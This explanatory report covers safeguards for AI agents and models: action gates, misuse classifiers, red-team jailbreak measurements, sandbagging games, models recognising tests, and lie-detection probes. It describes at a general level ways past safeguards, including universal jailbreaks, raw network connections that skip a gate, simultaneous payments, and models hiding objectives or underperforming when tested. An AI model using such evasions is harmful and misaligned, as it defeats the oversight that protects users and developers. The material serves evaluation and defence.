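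In the retail tasks, the shop's software already rejects many forbidden commands. Reddy and colleagues' checks did not improve results, as agents completed 37 of 64 attempts with the checks and 40 without them. The difference could be due to chance, but a programming error also caused the checks to block some corrected commands that the shop would have accepted.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked command with the correct solution to its task. The cancellation check blocked 161 commands, all correctly, while a check on baggage changes blocked 42, 40 of them incorrectly.

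Reddy and colleagues tested their checks on the same tasks they had written them for, and they ran the GPT-5.2 test only once, with five attempts per task. The explanation that came with each refusal may also account for part of the improvement.

In the Forge experiments, most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Checking an action usually took less than a thousandth of a second. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, called the system PCAS and reported that compliance rose from 48% to 93%. It also reported no violations with the monitor on, so the remaining 7% must have had another cause, probably unfinished tasks.

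LeanGuard did not improve task completion. When its refusals included reasons, completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. When they included only a notice that the command had not run, completion fell to 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be chance. Explaining a refusal therefore seems to help, as it may have for Reddy and colleagues.

Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden commands that changed records, and with it they carried out none. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 commands across two sets of runs, but it prevented fewer harmful changes than that, because agents often repeated a blocked command and many of the commands were simply invalid, such as attempts to use tools on the customer's own phone. Another 164 broke no rules except two that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's policy. A company that advertises how many actions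 its gate has blocked may be counting the same mistake several times.

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against planted and direct attacks on DTap, another benchmark. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time with the gate and 57.9% without it. But the agents had permission only to read information, not to change it, so they completed 12.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.1% without the gate. The telecoms results better show how well a gate can stop attacks without blocking ordinary work, because those tasks rarely required changes. In the telecoms tests, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed about 75% of ordinary tasks with or without the gate.

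### What a proof about a gate covers

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a mathematical definition of what LeanGuard's rules mean, separate from the code that applies them. They then gave a formal proof in Lean that, for every possible history, the code allows an action only when the definition permits it. Testing could cover only some histories and might miss an error that appears after an unusual sequence of events. The gate also refuses an action if information it needs is missing or unreadable.

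The proof covers the gate's code, not the language model, which would be far harder to verify. It also does not show that the rules are right. LeanGuard's rules for the three τ²-bench businesses take up 583 lines. An AI tool drafted them from the written policies and people corrected the drafts, but the proof would not reveal any error they missed.

Palumbo and colleagues state two further conditions for Forge. Every relevant action must pass through the gate before it takes effect, and the facts the gate uses must be true. The full guarantee for the payment cap is therefore that no recipient gets more than $500 a day if every payment goes through the gate, the gate's clock and totals are correct, and nobody changes its code. A proof can show that the cap follows from these conditions, but somebody still has to check that they hold.

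| Assumption | How it could fail | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules express the intended policy | The drafter leaves out an exception | Have a second person compare each rule with the policy, then try cases with known answers |
| Every relevant action passes through the gate | The agent writes code that connects to the bank directly | List every route to the outside and try to use each one without the gate |
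| The facts are true | The gate records consent that the customer never gave | Compare the gate's facts with the original records, and plant false claims |
| The history is complete and up to date | The gate checks one payment before it has recorded another | Send many requests at the same moment |
| The gate blocks actions when it breaks down | A crash lets the action through | Make the gate crash on purpose |
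| Nobody changes the gate or its rules without approval | The agent edits the list of approved recipients | Try to make changes from the agent's account |

Forge intercepts actions that agents take through several common software tools and ordinary web requests. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's code could still open a lower-level network connection that Forge doesn't monitor. It is safer for the gate to hold whatever is needed to carry out an action, as Fireblocks's gate does with the keys that authorise payments.

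Consent is particularly hard to establish. In the τ²-bench tests, LeanGuard relied on a separate model to read the conversation and decide whether the customer had confirmed an action. Sankar and colleagues found that this model sometimes produced incorrect evidence of confirmation. The gate then applied its rule correctly to a false record, and the proof did not protect against this error. A real company could use a confirmation button, so that no model would have to interpret the conversation.

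Timing can defeat even the payment cap. Suppose the agent proposes two payments of $300 to the same supplier at almost the same moment. If the gate checks the second before recording the first, both checks start from a total of zero and the gate lets $600 through. LeanGuard avoids this by recording each action before sending it. If it receives no confirmation that an action succeeded or failed, it keeps counting that action against the limit.

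Designers have to choose what happens when a gate breaks down. Reddy and colleagues' checks let an action through if they crashed, so that a programming error wouldn't block legitimate work. This was reasonable for an experiment, but a company using such a gate couldn't claim that it stops every forbidden payment, and an attacker who found a way to crash the check could bypass it.

A gate on actions also does not prevent harm from what the agent writes to the user. In the DTap tests, attacks of this kind on customer service and travel agents succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. An attacker who wants a medical agent to ignore a patient's allergy, for example, may only need the agent to give bad advice. To stop that, a safeguard has to check whether the answer itself is dangerous.

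## Measuring safeguards that only reduce the chance of harm

Deciding whether an answer is dangerous takes judgement, so nobody can prove that refusal training or a classifier will block every request for help with a weapon. But testers can measure how often these safeguards work, or how long it takes someone to get past them.

### What happens to a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of safeguards that could apply to such a request. An input classifier checks the request first. If it flags the request as harmful, it logs the incident and blocks the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, refusal training makes the model likely to decline. If the model writes the instructions anyway, an output classifier checks the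 request and the answer together and can block the answer before it reaches the user.

Usage monitoring and account bans affect a user's later requests. The company's software records suspicious requests, and a user who makes several of them gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and finally a ban. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. A ban can't take back an answer the user already has, and it slows the next attempt only if the company checks its customers' identities, because otherwise the user can open another account. Bengio and colleagues add that some misuse is hard for monitoring to detect, and that bans can get in the way of useful safety research.

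The company also has to keep these safeguards up to date. It pays people who report a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned about. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests. Once a skilled person finds one, many unskilled people can use it.

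### The five-step procedure

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a procedure for assessing safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, based the procedure on its tests of several companies' safeguards.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns its policies into requirements for the safeguards. A rule that users may not carry out cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
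2. **Plan the safeguards.** The plan can include system safeguards, such as classifiers, which stop a user from getting harmful answers. Access safeguards, such as bans, keep an attacker out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The procedure doesn't cover the theft of the model itself.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from red teaming, from fixed sets of test requests, or from automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
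4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that were strong at release can become weak when someone discovers a new jailbreak.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant outsiders for criticism and, if possible, publishes a version without the sensitive details.

The first step improves on a usage policy because it sets a requirement that the developer's system can fail to meet. But no classifier can satisfy an absolute requirement like "must prevent", so the developer still has to decide how much misuse is too much. In the last step, the developer judges its own evidence, and the procedure doesn't set a pass mark. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. Its answer is the example by Clymer and colleagues,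 several of whom work at the institute.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

In the example, an imaginary developer has an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer must show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, which it could state as deaths or financial losses per year.

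Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red team members then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. A curve for each tester shows the total number of requests fulfilled after each hour of work. If a tester gets nothing for 30 hours and then 50 good answers in an hour, they have probably found a universal jailbreak, and an average success rate would hide that jump.

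These scores are useful only if the testers try hard. In the example, the testers are contractors who earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk. They own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others. The contractors also get at least as much money, information and equipment as a novice would have.

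The developer evaluates account bans separately. If it banned testers during the main test, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be more erratic. Instead, the system only notifies a tester when it would have banned them, and the developer adds time to their score. A different red team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how much time to add. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. If replacing an account takes three days and a tester would have received four bans, the developer adds 12 days.

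The next step is to turn time into harm. Experts estimate how many novices make a serious attempt each year, how long they keep going, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time. They make this last estimate for a world without the assistant and for one with an unguarded version of it. In words, the formula is:

**added harm = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded assistant − chance of success without an assistant)**

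In this invented example, 20 novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and each success does $50 million of damage. Without an assistant, 1% of them succeed. With an unguarded assistant, 3% would succeed within 50 days and 10% within 100.

In the first 50 days, a novice with the unguarded assistant would make 100 requests. According to the red team's results, getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes another 50 days. A novice with the safeguarded assistant therefore needs 100 days to get as far as they would have got in 50, so 3% succeed:

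20 × $50 million × (0.03 − 0.01) = $20 million a year

The unguarded assistant would have added $90 million. The full model does the same calculation for people who give up at different times and averages the results.

If the threshold for added harm is $30 million, the developer can release the assistant. After the release, the red team keeps working and also searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks found by others. If the added harm is predicted to rise above the threshold based on the team's results, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant. The developer is meant to start responding before the risk crosses the threshold.

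Clymer and colleagues tested whether responding within a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice who gets the jailbreak still needs months of work to cause harm. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days, and leave that problem open.

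### The weakest assumptions in the example

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The number of attempts per year is a particularly weak input, because it rests on expert judgement and the result is directly proportional to it. If 200 novices tried each year instead of 20, the added harm would be $200 million, with the same safeguards and test results.

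The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. This is hard to believe, because news that a chatbot will now give weapons advice could persuade someone to try. The simulation also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, but an assistant could help someone plan a more destructive attack, which would increase the damage from each success.

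Another assumption is that the testers are better at finding jailbreaks than the average novice. They probably are, but after release far more people will look for jailbreaks than any company can hire, and a novice can copy the best one that anybody posts. The red team therefore has to keep searching for jailbreaks that other people have found. The argument also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

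Finally, the whole argument depends on the developer responding within a month. The evidence that it will is its own policy, which is a commitment and not a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release. An auditor could watch and time such a drill, which would be better evidence than the policy alone.

The example is still more useful than a general claim that safeguards are "robust", because it shows where the final number comes from. Someone who thinks 20 attempts a year is far too low can use a higher number and see whether the assistant still passes.

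### What 10,000 clean tests establish

A developer might prefer to offer simpler evidence, such as a test in which its safeguards stopped all of 10,000 harmful requests. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the safeguards could still fail on many other requests.

Let *p* be the true miss rate. If the tests are independent, the safeguards stop a single request with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* requests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

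(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

A miss rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day on a service that received a million requests a day like those in the test. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The estimate also depends on which requests the company counts. If only one in a thousand of its million daily requests is harmful, the 0.03% bound allows about two failures a week.

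The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the developer wrote 100 harmful requests and reworded each one 100 times. If all versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has closer to 100 tests than 10,000, and the bound is nearer 3%. A test of only chemical weapons questions would also provide little evidence about how the safeguard handles requests for help with hacking.

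The bound also applies to requests drawn at random from the same source as the test, whereas an attacker looks for requests that the safeguards miss. At a miss rate of 0.03%, someone who made 10,000 random attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked, so the miss rate on their later requests could be close to 100%. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards generally do worse against attacks designed to defeat them than against unintentional harm.

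For determined attackers, the time or money it takes to find a jailbreak is therefore more informative than a miss rate.

### Anthropic's results for its own classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for safeguards in commercial use. Its constitutional classifiers check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic used to generate their training examples. Anthropic measured all the figures in the table itself and published them in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

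| Measure | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 red-team attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic measured only what the first version of its classifiers added to the model's refusal training. The classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that would have got past that training alone.

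The low refusal rate and the most impressive red-team result came from different systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that people spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype, which refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then built an updated version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and tested it on artificially generated attacks. When Anthropic later offered rewards for breaking the system, someone found a universal jailbreak.

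The successor works in two stages. A probe, which is a classifier that needs very little compute, screens every exchange using the calculations inside the model as it writes. If the probe flags something, a stronger classifier examines the request and the answer together. The first version examined them separately, which let through some answers that looked harmless on their own. In tests by human red teamers, examining both together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but used 50% more compute. Screening out most exchanges with the probe brought compute use back down. Anthropic also found that the two classifiers detect different things, which makes them less likely to miss the same attacks.

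Out of a million harmless requests from ordinary users, the first version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 and the successor about 500. Anthropic measured the successor's 0.05% refusal rate over one month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes this as the rate on all production traffic, so the figure may include a few requests that the system was right to refuse.

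The result on harmful requests is harder to interpret. One failure in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand. If the attempts had been independent, the 95% upper bound would be about one in 42,000. But the red team made more than 100 attempts an hour for about 1,700 hours, so many were probably variations on the same idea. Dividing the first version's 4.4% by the successor's figure also wouldn't show how much better the successor is, because the 4.4% is a share of attacks and the successor's figure is a count of serious weaknesses.

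Some attacks on the classifiers also made the model's answers worse. With certain jailbreaks, its score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker may therefore get an answer too poor to use, which is why Clymer and colleagues grade answers by how helpful they are. Anthropic warns that the effect varied between jailbreaks and that attackers could find ones that reduce answer quality less.

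When Anthropic published these results, no red teamer had found a universal jailbreak for the successor. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, and US export controls led to a temporary shutdown of the model. According to CybersecAsia, Anthropic restored the model with an updated classifier, which it claims blocks that jailbreak more than 99% of the time. This figure is evidence that Anthropic fixed one problem, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses other attacks.

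### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system the institute has tested, but the time required has risen sharply for some systems. For two leading models released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get the older one to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the newer one.

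These figures cover one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A company can therefore publish an accurate figure for its strongest area and still have a model that is easy to misuse in others.

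More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. Using data from a public competition, the institute found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a more recent test, in which the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every harmful cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Its measurement therefore covers only the safeguards before the updates, and any assurance that the updates fixed the problem comes from OpenAI alone.

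The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The source is the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's own report on the model. OpenAI said it had fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

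The difference is large, but the novice in the example safety case has up to $30,000, so even the two stronger models might not keep such a person out. Failing to find a jailbreak also doesn't mean none exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyber attacks.

These safeguards can be useful even though testers keep finding jailbreaks, because seven hours of expert work could take a novice weeks, and the novice risks a ban. The institute also notes that its tests measure whether a model complies, and that the answer can still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay widespread misuse and give governments and companies time to prepare. This argument fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can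 cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the classifiers.

Effort is an incomplete measure because some jailbreaks give an attacker much more than others. In 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four factors: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Added capability matters most, so a jailbreak that offers only what criminals can already buy gets a low rating even if it is easy to find. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

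### How little is known about real use

Almost all of these figures come from tests in which somebody knew which requests were harmful. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is only limited evidence of how well safeguards work across the many ways people actually use AI, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. They also report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. One example tracks attacks that plant instructions in the material a model reads, against models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The developers reported the success rates, which are for attackers limited to 10 attempts.

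A developer can count the requests its safeguards blocked but not the harmful ones they missed. A thousand bans in a month could mean that monitoring catches nearly everyone who misuses the model, or only one in ten. To tell the difference, the developer would have to look for harmful exchanges among those it allowed, and these may be extremely rare. If one allowed exchange in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers who read 10,000 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none. They would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

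## Why safety properties are harder to verify than engineering claims

Those reviewers would at least know a harmful exchange when they read one. Some claims about AI systems concern traits that might not show up in any exchange, however many people read. A developer might make both of these claims about its product:

- "This filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests in a stated test set."
- "This model has no hidden objective."

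An engineering claim is about what a component does under stated conditions, and a stated test can settle it. For example, anyone who has a request filter and its test set can count the requests it blocks. A safety property is a claim that a system will not cause a stated harm, or does not have a dangerous trait, under any conditions it may meet. No test settles, for instance, whether a model has a hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues without revealing it, such as steering customers towards one supplier.

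### How the two claims differ

The filter claim covers only a fixed test set. If the set holds 1,000 requests and the filter blocks 950, the claim is true, whatever the filter does with other requests. The claim about the model covers every conversation it might have, with any user and in any language. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to do badly on maths questions asked in English and normally on those asked in other languages. An examiner who tested them only in French would have found nothing wrong. Adding English would fix that test, but another model's flaw might depend on the date or on a customer's name that nobody thinks to try.

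A single demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something, such as write a program that breaks into a test server, but a thousand failed attempts don't prove that it can't. The testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may have performed below its best. A run of clean results puts an upper limit on the estimated failure rate for requests like those in the test, but not for other requests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to score badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a single correct answer restored the models' full performance, which showed that the earlier scores, though accurately recorded, had badly understated what the models could do.

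Harm also depends on the whole system and its setting. Suppose a model correctly calculates a dose of 5 micrograms and sends the number 5 to an infusion pump that a nurse has set to milligrams. The pump delivers 5 milligrams, 1,000 times the intended dose, although the model and the pump both work as specified. The same model might do no harm in a hospital where a pharmacist checks each dose and its unit, but testing the model alone could not reveal this difference between the hospitals.

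A simple filter treats a request the same way whether it comes from a tester or a customer, but a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Two models with the same test record

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their argument on this last difference in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They work at the company Lexsi Labs, and their position paper reports no new experiment. They point out that a model that hides a trait during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so even a perfect record can't show which of the two a developer has built.

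Testing has value, but different claims need different kinds of evidence. Some need behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's outputs, while others need internal evidence, which comes from the calculations that produce those outputs.

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is internal evidence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
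| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

They add that methods for studying a model's internals are not yet mature enough to settle the last two claims on their own.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 out of 10,000 models (5%) have a hidden objective, and that 99% of the models without one pass a test.

| | Test that catches half of the bad models | Test that bad models pass as often as sound ones |
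|---|---|---|
| Bad models that pass | 250 of 500 | 495 of 500 |
| Sound models that pass | 9,405 of 9,500 | 9,405 of 9,500 |
| Chance that a model which passed is bad | 2.6% | 5% |

Passing the first test cuts the chance that a model has a hidden objective roughly in half. Neither passing nor failing the second test would change that chance, because five of the 100 models that failed it would have a hidden objective, the same proportion as before testing.

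If repeating the first test caught half of the remaining 250 bad models, the chance would fall to about 1.3%. But if those models passed because they recognised the test, they would pass again, and the chance would stay near 2.6%. The result also depends on the starting figure, which nobody knows how to measure. An assessor who started at 50% would still put the chance at about 34% after one pass on the better test.

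Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the argument in mathematical form. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model, for example that it is sound and that it hides an objective, and let *D* be a set of results that a test could produce. The test cannot distinguish the hypotheses if

P(*D* | θ) = P(*D* | θ′) for every possible *D*.

Both hypotheses then predict every result equally well, as in the right-hand column of the table. Santos-Grueiro proves that finite tests can leave this ambiguity if a model can detect some sign of being tested and is flexible enough to change its behaviour in response. He also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, that followed its rules perfectly when the prompt openly signalled a test but broke them when the prompt only implied one.

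This preprint shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that any commercial model is one. The ambiguity concerns only the hidden trait, so evaluators can still use the same tests to estimate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves under the conditions tested.

### How well models recognise tests

How much the argument matters in practice depends on whether real models can tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

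The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. All of these models now have successors, so the best current score may be higher.

Answering a direct question is easier than noticing a test unprompted. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether the models acted on what they recognised. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Writing style also affected the results. Every model in one comparison rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a different mix of transcripts could change the scores.

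Other research suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

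A score of 0.89 still leaves many mistakes, which would make an objective hard to hide for long. If a model recognised 90% of tests and misbehaved in the rest, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 independent tests. A more cautious model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. That would also limit the harm it did in ordinary use, but it could wait for an opportunity that testers can't easily imitate, such as months of access to a real company's accounts.

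### Searching for traits that researchers planted

An investigator can do more than run a fixed test. Researchers measure how well investigations work by training a model to have a secret trait and asking other people to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite a game from March 2025 in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did much better at uncovering a hidden objective than another team. By their description, the other team had no access to the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tools.

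The game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025 was harder because only some of the models deliberately underperformed on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It also gave models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use detectors that examined the models' internals.

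The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged the three other models as sandbaggers, largely because their oddities looked suspicious. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the missed sandbagger, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number it would have gotten by flagging every model.

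Taylor and colleagues had trained the models to sandbag, so they may have been harder to catch than a model that reasons openly about underperforming. The game had only one blue team and a few models, so we can't infer a general error rate from it. But it shows that even careful investigators can make serious errors, both by missing sandbagging and by seeing it where there is none.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied passages for the tested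 model to continue as plain text, which required no access to the tested model's internals. Tools that examined or altered the internals did worse than the best tool, and one reduced success to 22.3%.

These results suggest that a hidden objective can be found without internal evidence, but they are less useful for showing that a model has no hidden objective. Even the best tool failed in 42% of investigations, so finding nothing would not rule one out. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment could not measure false positives. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned it from written descriptions, but helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations. Nobody knows which of these a naturally occurring objective would resemble.

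### Detecting lies from a model's internals

Internal evidence could in principle distinguish two models with identical outputs. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, to use these activations to tell true statements from lies.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe of model internals on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and could not show which model was lying, which is the situation Seth and Sankarapu describe. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones.

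Other results are much less reliable.

| Test | Lies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: a model denies its hidden goal to a business customer | 94% | 2% |
| The same model denies the goal to a free user | 2% | 2% |
| *AgentDecept*: agents falsify information | 56.8% | 2% |
| The same probe with a stricter setting | 18.9% | 1% |
| Cooney and colleagues: an earlier probe, tested on models told to lie | 73.2% | 1% |

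The model in the first two rows steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but treated free users normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when it talks to a free user, the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal, so the probe finds no lie. An examiner who posed as a free user would have cleared the model. If the rates for individual answers applied to whole models, a clean result in the business setting would lower the 5% chance in the earlier example to about 0.3%, while a clean result in the free setting would leave it at 5%.

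In that experiment, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models and 0.63 on the worst. A simpler method did about as well on the typical model. It compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a high AUROC of 0.979 for its deception probe, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the probe caught fewer than one in five of the deceptive runs. AUROC averages performance over all detection thresholds, while a company that monitors millions of exchanges can use only the thresholds that produce very few false alarms. The probe was also at a disadvantage because it read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed text from Gemini's runs.

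The last row of the table corrects a well-known 2025 report that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found an error in how the published code set the threshold, and got 73.2%. They then tested detectors on 13 models trained to keep a secret. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Two existing detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe scored 0.65. A model that read the tested model's written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

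Testing a lie detector for AI models poses a difficulty that better probes won't remove. Researchers need models that they know are lying, so they must first establish that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose in some other way, which excludes the most worrying ones. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

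### What 21 governance documents ask for

Seth and Sankarapu also argue that governments already expect proof of these properties. They reviewed 21 laws, standards, voluntary codes and similar documents, and rated whether outside evaluators could check the relevant claims with the access they usually get.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check some claims routinely and others only in part | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
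| Outsiders could check the claims in part, with special access | 16 | EU duties for models with systemic risk; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Outsiders lack the access they would need | 3 | EU rules on human oversight; California's SB 53; the vetoed bill SB 1047 |
| No rating | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries in their review against the original legal text. Their table lists three entries in the worst category, but they count four in their discussion, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. They write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, but the law includes them. They also rate SB 53 worse than four other documents for which they record the same access requirement.

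The more important problem is how Seth and Sankarapu decide what a law demands. They infer that SB 53's reports on catastrophic risk presuppose an ability to establish, among other things, that a model has no hidden objectives, but a developer can comply without claiming this. They acknowledge that many of the documents they review deliberately require a sound process, not proof of an outcome. Their review is therefore better evidence that governments rely on tests and paperwork than that governments demand proof that a property is absent. The argument about identical test records doesn't depend on the review.

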